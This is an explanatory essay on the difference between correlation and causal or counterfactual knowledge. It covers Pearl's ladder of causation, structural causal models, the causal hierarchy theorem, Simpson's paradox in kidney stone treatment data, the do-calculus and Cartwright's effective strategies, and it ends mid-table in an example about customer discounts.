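# Understanding a pattern and merely correlating with it: why counterfactual knowledge matters

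## What is the difference between spotting a pattern and knowing how outcomes would change?

Two things are correlated when learning about one changes how likely the other is. Knowing how an outcome would change if something else were different is another kind of knowledge, which philosophers call causal or counterfactual. People easily confuse this with knowing a correlation, partly because causes tend to produce correlations. David Hume did so in 1748, when he defined a cause as an object that another regularly follows and then, as if it were the same thing, as an object without which the other would never have existed. But a forecaster, a rat or a computer program can track a correlation perfectly and still be unable to predict what would happen if someone changed something.

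### A barometer and a hundred days

When the air pressure over a region falls, the needle of a barometer falls too, and a storm often follows. The needle itself has no influence on the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) traces the example to a 1969 work by Jeffrey. Suppose someone keeps a log for 100 days and it comes out like this (the numbers are invented):

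| | Storm | No storm | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure low, needle low | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Pressure high, needle high | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The log has 20 days with a low barometer needle, and 16 of them were stormy, so the probability of a storm when the needle is low is 0.8. We write this as P(storm | needle low) = 0.8, where P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that we see". The general definition is P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X), which here is 0.16 / 0.20. Storms occurred on 20 of the 100 days, so the probability without looking at the needle is only 0.2. On days with a high needle, it is 4/80, or 0.05. The needle and storms are therefore strongly correlated, and checking the needle helps when planning a picnic.

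Now suppose someone picks a day at random and pushes the needle down with a finger, which doesn't change the air pressure. There is a 0.2 probability that it is a low-pressure day, when the chance of a storm is 0.8, and a 0.8 probability that it is some other day, when the chance is 0.05. The probability of a storm is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, the same as for a day we know nothing about. This is written P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.2, where "do" means that someone set the needle from outside, regardless of what would normally have moved it.

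Last, take one day when the needle was low and it stormed. If someone had jammed the needle high that morning, the same storm would still have come, because the pressure would have been just as low. A naive reader of the log would wrongly conclude that a high needle would almost certainly have prevented the storm, because storms came on only 5% of the days with a high needle.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to put such questions into mathematical form, calls them questions of association, intervention and counterfactual, the three rungs of his "ladder of causation". *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a two-page summary of the scheme, pairs the rungs with seeing, doing and imagining. Its medical examples are what we can learn about a disease from a symptom, whether aspirin will cure my headache if I take it, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. A counterfactual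 question has its own notation, P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), which means the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. For the jammed needle, this probability is 1. A model that answers counterfactual questions can answer the other two kinds as well, but moving up the ladder is harder. For example, nobody can re-run a drug trial on the patients who took the drug and watch how they do without it.

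### What a classifier computes

A classifier assigns a label to an input, usually by rules learned from examples that are already labeled. A spam filter is one, and a program that takes needle readings and outputs "storm" or "no storm" would be another. Trained on the log, this program would estimate P(storm | needle reading) and pick the likelier label, so it would output "storm" for a low reading and "no storm" for a high one. That rule is right on 16 + 76 = 92 of the 100 days, and no rule based only on the needle can do better. If the program outputs probabilities instead, 0.8 for a low reading and 0.05 for a high one, it answers the association question perfectly. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) places supervised learning, the usual way of training classifiers, at the level of association.

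But the 0.2 for the pushed needle came from both the log and the assumption that the needle has no influence on the weather. In an imaginary second town, the weather office has wired its barometer to a cloud-seeding machine. Low pressure moves the needle down, which starts the machine, and the machine brings on a storm 16 times out of 20. When the needle is high, the machine stays off, and 4 days in 80 are stormy anyway. This town's log is identical to the first town's, but pushing the needle down on a random day here would make the chance of a storm 0.8. If someone had jammed the needle high on a stormy day, there would probably have been no storm.

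The classifier takes the same readings, gives the same outputs and earns the same score in both towns. The answers to the intervention and counterfactual questions differ between the towns, so the score cannot settle them. Nor does it help to log a million days, as long as the needle follows the pressure without fail. (Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this, that for almost all causal systems data from one level leave questions at higher levels open.)

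### Arrows, and what an intervention does to them

A causal graph has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each variable to any other it directly influences. In the first town, arrows run from pressure to needle and from pressure to storm, but no arrow joins needle and storm. In the second town, the arrows form a chain from pressure to needle to storm.

Pressure in the first town is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither affects the other. Confounders can also distort a real effect. Pearl and Mackenzie, in *The Book of Why*, ask what happens when a shop doubles the price of toothpaste. The shop's sales records may include weeks when the price was that high. But perhaps toothpaste was scarce in those weeks and every other shop had raised its price too, so customers had nowhere cheaper to go. If the shop raises its price alone, it may lose many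 more customers than it did in those weeks.

To represent an intervention on a graph, one erases every arrow that points into the chosen variable, sets that variable by hand and leaves the rest alone. In the first town, pushing the needle removes the arrow from pressure to needle, so no path joins needle and storm, and the correlation disappears. In the second town, the arrow from needle to storm remains. The graph shows only which variables depend on which. A causal model adds equations or probabilities that describe how they depend on each other, so it can be used to work out the result of each intervention. *Causal Models* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) uses the example of a gas grill whose flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not). To work out what happens when someone lights a low flame with kerosene and a match, one replaces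 that equation with "flame = 1" and solves the others as before, which gives rare meat at any setting of the gas knob.

It matters that the person who pushed the needle chose the day by lot. Suppose instead that a sailor pushes the needle down only when another instrument shows that the pressure is falling. Pushing the needle will then correlate with storms again, even though it still has no effect on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a case like this against theories that define causes by what free human action can bring about. The sailor acts freely, but the action depends on the pressure, so it is not an intervention in the required sense. The entry also rules out manipulations that affect the outcome other than through the supposed cause, as when being handed pills helps patients recover but the drug in the pills does nothing.

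Observing a change and causing it can lead to the same probability of an outcome. If nothing else causes both changes in air pressure and storms, then lowering the pressure itself would be followed by storms with probability 0.8, just as when the pressure falls naturally. A classifier that uses pressure readings would then also give the right probability for the intervention, but its score would not show this.

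### Knowing that and knowing why

Someone who has memorised the log knows that a storm is likely when the barometer's needle is low, and someone who also understands the role of air pressure knows why. In ordinary conditions the two make identical forecasts, which is enough for many purposes. Pearl and Mackenzie give the example of an owl, which hunts well without understanding why the rat always takes the same path. The forecasts differ when a child plays with the needle, or when someone carries the barometer up a mountain, where the thinner air keeps the needle low in all weather. The person who only memorised the log keeps forecasting storms, while the person who knows why the needle moves can tell that it no longer helps predict them.

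This report uses the term *counterfactual grip* for knowing, over a range of cases, how an outcome would change if an input were different, since this ability has no standard name. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding involves anything more.

The phrase "over a range of cases" matters because a single right answer proves little. Pearl and Mackenzie describe a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot on a captain's signal and the prisoner dies. If one soldier had held his fire, the other's bullet would still have killed the prisoner. Similarly, the storm would still have come if the needle had jammed. But only the soldier's shot can cause the outcome. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what would happen if the other soldier also held his fire.

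### One word for two questions

In everyday talk, "counterfactual" has a broader meaning than in Pearl's vocabulary. It covers questions about what would happen if someone did something as well as questions about what would have happened in a case already over, and so do "counterfactual knowledge" and "counterfactual grip". In *Understanding Counterfactuals and Causation*, Hoerl, McCormack and Beck give an example of each kind. One is the remark that Concorde would not have crashed if a piece of metal had not burst its tyre, and the other is the remark that a plant would flower next year if the speaker were to prune it soon. They add that some theorists would not call the remark about the plant, which is about an open future, a counterfactual. The statistician A. Philip Dawid also uses the term more strictly. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he complains that people, including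 philosophers, often say "counterfactual" when they mean "hypothetical", and that the confusion annoys him enormously.

A dice game in the online tutorial *What is a Counterfactual* illustrates the difference between an intervention question and a counterfactual one. A player names a number, the dealer rolls a die, and the player wins if the guess is within one of the roll. The intervention question is how likely Mary is to win if we advise her to play 4. Her chance is 1/2, since she would win on a roll of 3, 4 or 5. The counterfactual question is how likely she would have been to win with a 4, given that she played 2 and lost. Since she lost, the die must have come up 4, 5 or 6, and a guess of 4 wins on two of those, so the answer is 2/3.

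The answer is 2/3 only if the die would have landed the same way had she guessed 4. Some dealers might roll with the other hand when the player picks a different number. A guess of 4 would then have meant a fresh roll, her loss with the 2 would tell us nothing about that roll, and the answer would be 1/2 again. Both kinds of dealer would produce the same rates of wins and losses, however we told any number of Marys to guess. So we could know what every intervention would do and still not know what would have happened in this case.

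How much this matters in practice is less clear, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) treats it as in many ways still an open question. The intervention question is usually the one that matters for deciding what to do next. The counterfactual question is harder to avoid when people assign blame or credit for something that has already happened. A civil court, for example, asks whether the injury would have occurred without the defendant's conduct.

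### Two ways of taking a stand

Unlike a barometer, which only registers low pressure, people take stands in two senses, and both draw on knowledge of how things would change.

One use of knowing how outcomes would change is choosing an action. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) gives the example of a person with a headache and two aspirin tablets. The person considers how long the headache might last after taking the tablets, with a probability for each length of time, does the same for not taking them, and picks the option with the better prospects. Both sets of probabilities describe what would happen under an intervention. Data on how long headaches last among people who happen to have taken aspirin may not give these probabilities, since those people may have had worse headaches to begin with.

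The other is to make a claim. In an example from *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), Ann took aspirin and her headache went away after 30 minutes. She has no decision left to make, and nobody disputes what she took or how she feels. But if she tells a friend that the aspirin cured her headache, she is also claiming, roughly, that it would not have gone so soon without the tablets, and the friend may ask her to defend that. Hoerl and colleagues discuss the view that a person needs some ability to reason about counterfactuals to grasp what a causal claim commits its speaker to.

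Claims that mention no causes can also require causal knowledge. Someone who predicts a storm from a barometer needle should take the prediction back on learning that a child has been pushing the needle, but they can only see why if they know what normally moves it.

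## Can data about what goes with what settle what would happen if something changed?

Two towns can have the same weather log and still differ in what would happen if someone pushed the barometer needle. Such cases are not rare, and a better analysis of the log would not reveal the difference. Showing why requires a more exact definition of a causal model.

### What a structural causal model contains

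A structural causal model has background variables, usually written U, which stand for whatever the model leaves unexplained, such as a patient's genes or the way a coin tumbles. The model assigns probabilities to their values. Every other variable has an equation that determines its value from background variables and other variables in the model. Bareinboim and colleagues assume one can solve the equations one after another, so that no variable is among its own causes. The values of the background variables then determine all the others, so all the chance in the model comes from the background variables.

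As an example, let X be a fair coin (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and let Y be the display of a machine that copies the coin correctly 80% of the time:

- X ← U<sub>1</sub>
- Y ← X if U<sub>2</sub> = 0, and the opposite of X if U<sub>2</sub> = 1

U<sub>1</sub> is 1 with probability 0.5. U<sub>2</sub>, which stands for a copying error, is 1 with probability 0.2, independently of U<sub>1</sub>. The arrow means the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, not the other way round.

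As with the gas grill, an intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, including the background probabilities. For do(X = 1), someone turns the coin heads up by hand, and the first line becomes X ← 1. The idea came from economists in the 1940s, and two later economists, Strotz and Wold, called it "wiping out" an equation.

### Which coin copies which

If we watch the coin and the machine for long enough, the four possible combinations turn up with these frequencies:

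| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Now suppose Y is the fair coin and X is the machine that copies it, again with errors 20% of the time. The table is identical. In both cases P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

The two models make different predictions when someone sets X to 1 by hand. If Y copies X, Y's equation still applies, and Y will be 1 with probability 0.8. If X copies Y, setting X removes the copying equation but doesn't affect the coin that determines Y, so Y will be 1 with probability 0.5. Setting X to 1 therefore helps someone who wants Y to be 1 only if Y copies X.

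Adding a third variable does not necessarily reveal the direction of causation. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y with the same chain reversed. With suitable error rates, the two chains produce identical observed frequencies. In both, knowing X does not help predict Y once we know Z, so the two chains also share the same pattern of independence.

### A trial with two explanations

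Experiments avoid this problem but, as Mary's dice game showed, they can still leave open what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose researchers toss a fair coin for each patient, give a treatment on heads and nothing on tails, and find that half the patients in each group recover and half die. The obvious explanation is that the treatment does nothing, so Y ← U, where Y = 1 means recovery and U is a background variable that is 1 for half of all patients. But the treatment could also reverse every patient's outcome, saving those who would have died and killing those who would have recovered. Then Y ← X xor U, where X = 1 means the patient was treated and Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

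| Patients | Without treatment | With treatment, if it affects nobody | With treatment, if it reverses outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (U = 1) | Recover | Recover | Die |
| Half (U = 0) | Die | Die | Recover |

Half the patients recover in every column, so a trial of any size gives the same results whichever model is true.

Bareinboim and colleagues use an equivalent pair of models and ask about a patient who took the treatment and died. Would this patient have lived without it? *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives the standard procedure in three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction:

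1. Update the probabilities of the background variables using what happened.
2. Replace the equation for whatever is supposed to have been different.
3. Solve the equations with the updated background.

If the treatment affects nobody, a treated patient who died must have had U = 0. Setting X to 0 leaves Y at 0, so the patient would have died without the treatment too. If the treatment reverses outcomes, the same patient must have had U = 1. Setting X to 0 then gives Y = 1, so the patient would have lived, which means the treatment killed them.

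The first step makes this a question about a particular case. If we know nothing about the patient, we have nothing to update on, and, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out, the procedure answers an ordinary intervention question. Here that answer is 1/2 on both models.

Trial results do limit the counterfactual answers. If 90% of patients recover with a treatment and 10% recover without it, then at least 80% of patients must be people who would recover only with it, since at most 10% would recover either way. If 50% recover in each group, the share who would recover only with the treatment could be anything from 0 to 50%, and the two models above are the two extremes.

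Someone with the whole model can answer all three kinds of question, and the answers can support different conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which in this model only resistant patients have. As a result, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones, so the drug looks effective. But if everyone had to take it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. Among patients who went untreated and died, the drug would have saved about 2%. The doctors are still choosing well, since 74% of the patients they treat survive and only about 60% of them would have survived without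 the drug.

### How often the levels come apart

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved, generalises these examples. According to the theorem, data at one level, such as association, are almost never enough to answer every question at a higher level. They are enough only if the higher level "collapses" into the lower one, meaning that every model that has the same observed variables as the true model and matches it on all lower-level questions also matches it on all higher-level questions.

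"Almost" has a technical meaning here. The models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random has probability 0 of being one of them, as long as the draw spreads its probability smoothly over the possibilities. Such models still exist, just as a point on a dartboard exists even though a dart has probability 0 of hitting it exactly. For example, if Y copies a fair coin X without error, experiments show that Y always takes whatever value someone gives X, and this settles every counterfactual about the two.

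No exceptions exist for the step from association to intervention. Observed frequencies never determine the results of all interventions, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also shows. The proof uses a simple trick. Whenever some variables depend on each other, one can build a rival model in which a single hidden variable drives all of them and none of them affects any other. The rival reproduces every observed frequency, but in it no intervention on one variable does anything to the rest. (If the variables are all independent to begin with, one builds a rival with an effect that the frequencies conceal, much like the treatment that reverses outcomes.)

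We can't infer from the theorem how common the exceptions are in the world, because nobody knows whether real mechanisms are distributed anything like a smooth random draw. Light switches and door locks copy their inputs almost without error, and people can often work out what would have happened if someone had used them differently. The theorem also doesn't identify which questions can't be answered from the data, so in a particular case the question we care about may still be answerable.

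As with the weather log, more data of the same kind does not help. The two coin models predict exactly the same frequencies in the table, so each new pair of values is equally probable under both. Someone who starts out giving the models even odds should still give them even odds after a million pairs. More computing power doesn't help either, because nothing in the record distinguishes the models.

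Data about what goes with what can't settle what would happen if something changed without assumptions from outside the data. Bareinboim and colleagues quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this, "no causes in, no causes out". *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the main statistical frameworks, likewise treats the need for extra assumptions as one difference between studying interventions and analyzing associations. In practice, a small amount of causal knowledge can help a great deal.

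### Kidney stones

Between 1972 and 1985, a group of London hospitals treated 350 patients' kidney stones with open surgery and another 350 patients' with a form of keyhole surgery. The treatment counted as a success if after three months the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm, according to *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention* (2023). The online essay *Confounding* gives the results, which come from a 1986 study by Charig and colleagues:

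| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole surgery | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Keyhole surgery had the higher success rate overall, but open surgery did better on both small and large stones. Reversals like this are called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* traces them to Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903.

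Large stones are harder to treat, and doctors tried to reserve open surgery for patients who had them. About 75% of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with 23% of the keyhole patients. The overall rates therefore compare open surgery on mostly hard cases with keyhole surgery on mostly easy ones.

To estimate what would happen if every patient had the same operation, we can apply each operation's success rates to the same mix of cases. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. The adjusted success rate for open surgery is 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73, or about 83%. For keyhole surgery it is 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.69, or about 78%. This is almost exactly the reverse of the unadjusted rates.

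The general version of this calculation is the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here x is the operation, y is success and z is the size of the stones, and Σ<sub>z</sub> means we add over all values of z. The ordinary success rate, P(y | x), is the same sum with P(z | x) in place of P(z). So the only change is that we weight each group by its share of all patients instead of its share of those who had that operation.

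Adjusting for stone size gives the right answer only under certain assumptions. One, stated in *Confounding*, is that the chance of success depends on the patient's condition and the procedure in a way that stays the same when doctors change how they choose between procedures. Another is that nothing else needs adjusting for. *Confounding* points out that experienced surgeons may have been available for only some operations, and that if we could account for this, the conclusion might reverse again.

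### Why the table doesn't settle whether to adjust

*A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) uses a hypothetical case to show that adjusting can be a mistake. It keeps every number in the table but changes the columns from small and large stones to patients without and with an infection after the operation. The operation would now affect which column a patient ends up in, with 75% of open-surgery patients getting infections, compared with 23% of keyhole patients. Adjusting would compare the operations as if both led to infections equally often, which hides one of the main reasons to avoid open surgery. If nothing else confounds the comparison, the unadjusted rates of 78% and 83% are the right ones to use, and patients should choose keyhole surgery.

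*Causal Confirmation Measures* (Lu, 2023) gives a similar example with a drug for high blood pressure. The drug has a side effect that makes recovery less likely both among patients with high blood pressure and among patients with low blood pressure. But it also moves patients from the first group to the second, where more of them recover, and overall it does more good than harm. An estimate that adjusts for blood pressure would include the side effect but miss this benefit.

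Sometimes both figures are useful because they answer different questions. In 1973, the graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, although most departments accepted a larger share of women than of men. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected a larger share of applicants. Lu treats the choice between the two sets of figures as a matter of perspective, but one can be more specific. If being a woman influenced where people applied, the overall gap includes that influence, whereas the figures for each department come closer to showing how reviewers treated the applications.

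The rule that tells researchers what to adjust for is the back-door criterion. They should choose variables that the treatment doesn't influence and that block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Stone size passes this test, and infection fails it. Both conditions are about arrows, and a table of frequencies has none. (Nor does every reversal come from a confounder, as Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, argue, so finding one doesn't show that there is something to adjust for.)

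### What randomisation does

Researchers who don't know what to adjust for can assign treatments by rolling dice. In the model, this replaces the equation for the treatment with one that contains only the dice, so no arrow runs into the treatment from the size of the stones, the surgeon's experience or any other factor, including those nobody has thought of. The treatment groups may still differ by chance, but the difference shrinks as the trial grows, and each treatment's success rate becomes a good estimate of what would happen if everyone had it.

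Even a million passive observations of the two coins could not show which one copies the other, but randomisation quickly would. Suppose someone sets X at random 100 times. Y will match it about 80 times if Y copies X, and about 50 times if X copies Y.

Even a randomised trial relies on the assumption that random assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives the example of patients who become anxious because chance decides which drug they get. If the anxiety interferes with how the drug normally works, the trial will give the wrong result for people outside it. Randomisation also cannot always distinguish a treatment that does nothing from one that reverses every outcome. In many cases nobody can run a trial, because doctors won't leave the choice of treatment to chance when they think they know what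 is best for the patient.

### Getting rid of the "do"

When no trial is possible, people may still know a good part of the causal graph. The do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995, is a method for working out whether a graph and a set of observations are enough to answer a question about an intervention. It consists of three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain "do". One lets us drop an irrelevant observation, another lets us treat an intervention as an observation, and the last lets us drop an intervention that has no effect. Each rule applies only if the relevant variables are independent in the graph once we erase certain arrows. If the rules can remove every "do", we can calculate the resulting formula from ordinary data.

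The adjustment formula is one result of these rules, but they also work in less obvious cases. Suppose that sicker patients are more likely to take a drug and less likely to recover, and that nobody recorded how sick they were. We cannot adjust for sickness. But suppose we also know that the drug works only by way of its level in the blood, and that sickness affects this level only by affecting who takes the drug. Then we can divide the problem in two. The effect of taking the drug on its level in the blood has no confounder, so we can read it directly from the data. The effect of the level on recovery does have one, but adjusting for who took the drug blocks the path that runs through sickness. Putting the two effects together gives the effect of the drug on recovery:

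P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z | x) Σ<sub>x′</sub> P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

In this formula, z is the level in the blood, and x′ has two values, taking the drug and not taking it. The formula contains no "do" and no variable for how sick anyone was.

Observational data can't settle the effect of X on Y when X affects Y, a hidden variable affects both, and nothing else is measured. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with this causal graph that agree on all observed frequencies. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. Other researchers have proved that the do-calculus is complete, so if its rules can't remove the "do", no other method could get the answer from the same graph and data without further assumptions. Bareinboim (2025) describes the whole process as an engine that takes in a question, some data and a set of causal assumptions,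 and returns whether the question has an answer, but this engine does not check whether the assumptions are true.

### Getting the arrows from the data

Some methods try to work out the arrows as well, by assuming something about the traces that causes leave in data. Papineau states two such assumptions, which he calls bridge principles because they connect facts about correlation with facts about causes. Reichenbach's Principle holds that if two quantities are correlated, then one causes the other or they have a common cause. The Faithfulness Condition holds that if two quantities are not correlated, then neither causes the other and they have no common cause. (Both have more general versions for correlations that disappear when one holds other quantities fixed.)

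Suppose anxiety and weight are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with blood pressure. If blood pressure affected both anxiety and weight, they would have a common cause and should be correlated. If anxiety affected blood pressure and blood pressure affected weight, they should be correlated too. The only remaining possibility is that anxiety and weight both affect blood pressure. We reached this conclusion without intervening on anything or using information about which came first.

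The argument holds only if we have measured every common cause of the quantities on our list. If social class affects both anxiety and blood pressure, the same correlations could appear even if anxiety has no effect on blood pressure. Papineau notes that researchers in some academic fields worry about this more than those in others. Many epidemiologists think they can deal with it by choosing carefully what to measure, while enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine tend to trust only randomised trials.

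With only two variables there is no such pattern to use, but assumptions about noise can sometimes help. Suppose the coin X is biased and lands heads (1) 90% of the time, and Y still copies it with an error rate of 20%. Then both are 1 in 72% of cases, both are 0 in 8%, X is 1 and Y is 0 in 18%, and X is 0 and Y is 1 in 2%. If we instead describe X as the copy, it has to be wrong in about 3% of cases when Y is 1 (0.02 / 0.74) and in about 69% when Y is 0 (0.18 / 0.26). So if we assume that copying errors are equally likely whether the original is 0 or 1, Y must be the copy.

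The method depends heavily on this assumption. A machine that errs 3% of the time on one side of a coin and 69% on the other would be strange, but it would produce exactly the same data. If the coin is fair, as in the original example, the error rate is 20% in both directions and the method gives no answer.

Researchers may defend such assumptions by appealing to what they know about the subject or, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* notes, by arguing that an assumption excludes only a measure-zero set of possible models. People often defend faithfulness this way, since it fails only when two influences cancel exactly. But with limited data, influences that nearly cancel look just like ones that cancel exactly, and Papineau calls this a real danger for researchers.

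### Could the whole pattern of correlations still fix the causes?

All the examples so far used a fixed list of variables. A follower of Hume, who thinks causation is only a pattern in what happens, can reply that such a list covers just a small piece of the pattern. We may not be able to tell from two coins alone which one copies the other, but we might be able to if we also had the facts about everything else.

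The bridge principles give this reply some force. If X and Y are correlated and we don't know which is the cause, it would help to find a Z that is correlated with Y but not with X. If Y caused X, anything correlated with Y should also be correlated with X, so X must be the cause. In the blood pressure example, Z was weight. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved in 1993 that whenever the correlations within a set of quantities leave a causal direction open under the bridge principles, there are further possible correlations that would settle it. Papineau acknowledges that these correlations may not actually exist.

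Papineau once held that causal facts simply are facts about correlations, and defended this in papers from 1992 and 2001. He now rejects it because faithfulness can fail. In an example from Hesslow, birth control pills directly raise the risk of blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancies, which themselves raise the risk. If the two effects cancelled exactly, pills and clots would be uncorrelated, while each was still correlated with pregnancy. The reasoning that worked for anxiety and weight would then lead to the conclusion that blood clots cause pregnancy. An exact balance would be a freak coincidence, and a working scientist can reasonably ignore it. But if causes were nothing more than correlations, it would have to be impossible, and it clearly isn't. (Cartwright had objected to such reductions on other grounds, arguing that probabilities alone can't separate effective strategies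 from ineffective ones.)

The treatment that reverses everyone's outcome is another case of this, because it determines who lives but is uncorrelated with recovery. Measuring the background variable U as well would not show that recovery is the effect. Treatment, recovery and U form a symmetrical pattern in which no two are correlated and any two determine the third. To identify the effect, we would have to know something more, such as that the researchers assigned the treatment by coin toss.

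Papineau's new theory keeps part of Hume's idea. It starts from equations much like those of a structural causal model, such as one that makes blood pressure depend on weight, anxiety and a noise term for everything else. These equations can be rearranged algebraically so that weight and anxiety depend on blood pressure, but noise terms that were independent before are then no longer independent. Papineau proposes that the causal direction is the one in which the noise terms are independent, and that to be a cause is to come earlier in such a system of laws. He calls this a return to the view that causation is a matter of regularities, though the regularities are now laws underlying the correlations.

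The theory has its own difficulties with coincidences. With two fair coins, the errors are independent in both directions, so noise alone doesn't determine which direction is right. Papineau accepts that some systems of equations can have independent noise and still imply the wrong direction. He replies that these systems are artificial, for instance because their equations aren't really laws or because they stop working when one adds further quantities. He leaves the detailed defence of this reply to a forthcoming book.

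Even if Papineau's theory is right, it doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem. His theory is about what makes causal claims true, while the theorem is about what follows from data on a given set of variables. The complete pattern of events might determine which coin copies which, but someone with a record of only the two coins still couldn't tell.

It is less clear whether the complete pattern settles what would have happened to the patient who took the treatment and died, had he or she not taken it. If U stands for a gene, doctors could in principle test for it and find that the treatment kills people who have it and saves people who don't. But U might stand for pure chance, which quantum mechanics seems to allow, and then there would be nothing about the patient to measure. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any truth in that case about how the patient would have done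 without the treatment, and Papineau doubts that our everyday idea of causation is precise enough to decide.

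## Why does choosing an action take more than a good prediction?

Doctors have to decide what to give the next patient, even if there is no truth about how the patient who died would have done without the treatment. To choose well, they need to know what each option would cause. An accurate forecast based on past patients may not tell them that, and Nancy Cartwright used a letter about life insurance to explain why.

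### The insurance letter

Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, describes a letter from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. The company admitted that buying a policy wouldn't make her live longer, but said that its customers lived longer, on average, than those of ordinary insurers.

Cartwright treats it as an objective fact that buying the policy does not make people live longer. In another of her examples, canal builders in Central America found that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria from spreading, but burying contaminated blankets did not. These facts did not depend on what anyone believed about malaria or how much they cared about stopping it.

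Decision theorists often measured how well a strategy S serves a goal G by checking whether P(G | S) is greater than P(G). By this measure, buying the TIAA policy looks like a good way to live longer. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 80% of people with healthy habits live to 85 and 40% of everyone else does, regardless of who insures them. If 75% of TIAA's customers and 25% of other companies' customers have healthy habits, then 70% of TIAA's customers will live to 85, compared with 50% of the others.

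A correlation can also hide a cause. If most smokers exercised, and exercise protected the heart more than smoking damaged it, smokers could have less heart disease than non-smokers. Cartwright's remedy is to compare only people who are alike in every other cause of the outcome, a situation she calls causally homogeneous. Her condition says that C causes E if and only if

P(E | C, K) > P(E | K) for every K,

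where K is a complete list of the other causes of E, saying which are present and which are absent. (It leaves out the steps by which C itself brings E about.) Smoking passes this test if it makes heart disease more likely both among people who exercise and among people who don't.

Requiring a cause to work in every situation is demanding. Swallowing an acid can kill, and so can swallowing an alkali, but swallowing both may do no harm. Cartwright handles this case by splitting it into separate causal laws, such as that acid without alkali causes death. Other philosophers have dropped the requirement.

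To judge a strategy, we average over the situations the person might be in. S is then an effective strategy for G if

Σ<sub>K</sub> P(G | S, K) P(K) > Σ<sub>K</sub> P(G | K) P(K).

The left-hand side is the adjustment formula from the kidney stone example, with K in place of stone size. For someone who is equally likely to have healthy habits or not, the chance of living to 85 is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, with or without the policy.

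These formulas contain only ordinary probabilities, but we can't decide what goes into K from associations alone. Cartwright argues that it must contain all the other causes and nothing else. The admission figures for each department seemed to show that Berkeley wasn't discriminating against women. Nobody would have accepted the same defence if the gap between men and women had instead disappeared among applicants who were equally good at roller skating, because we already believe that the choice of department affects an applicant's chances and that skating doesn't. Statistical tests can't reliably weed out variables like skating, since an irrelevant variable may show a stable correlation in sample after sample.

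Cartwright concludes that the difference between effective and ineffective strategies depends on causal laws, and that two worlds could share all their laws of association but differ in their causal laws. Followers of Hume find this hard to accept. In *Humean Effective Strategies*, Hoefer (2003) replies on their behalf that strategies work because of stable arrangements of parts that reliably turn certain inputs into certain outputs. Hoefer argues that with these arrangements and a Humean account of objective chance, we don't need causal laws as a basic ingredient of the world. This reply concerns what causal laws are, so someone deciding whether to buy the policy would still need to know how such an arrangement works, which they can't learn from the average lifespan of policyholders.

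### Which customer should get the discount?

The usual way to compare options is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If the probabilities are to describe what an act would bring about, the expected value of act a is

EV(a) = Σ<sub>o</sub> P(o | do(a)) V(o),

where o runs over the possible outcomes and V(o) is the value of each.

Suppose a phone company is about to lose some customers and can offer a discount to one of them. The discount costs $10, and a customer who stays is worth $100.

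| | Chance of leaving without the discount | Chance of leaving with it | Expected value without it | Expected value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 0.60 | 0.58 | $40 | $32 |
| Customer B | 0.30 | 0.15 | $70 | $75 |

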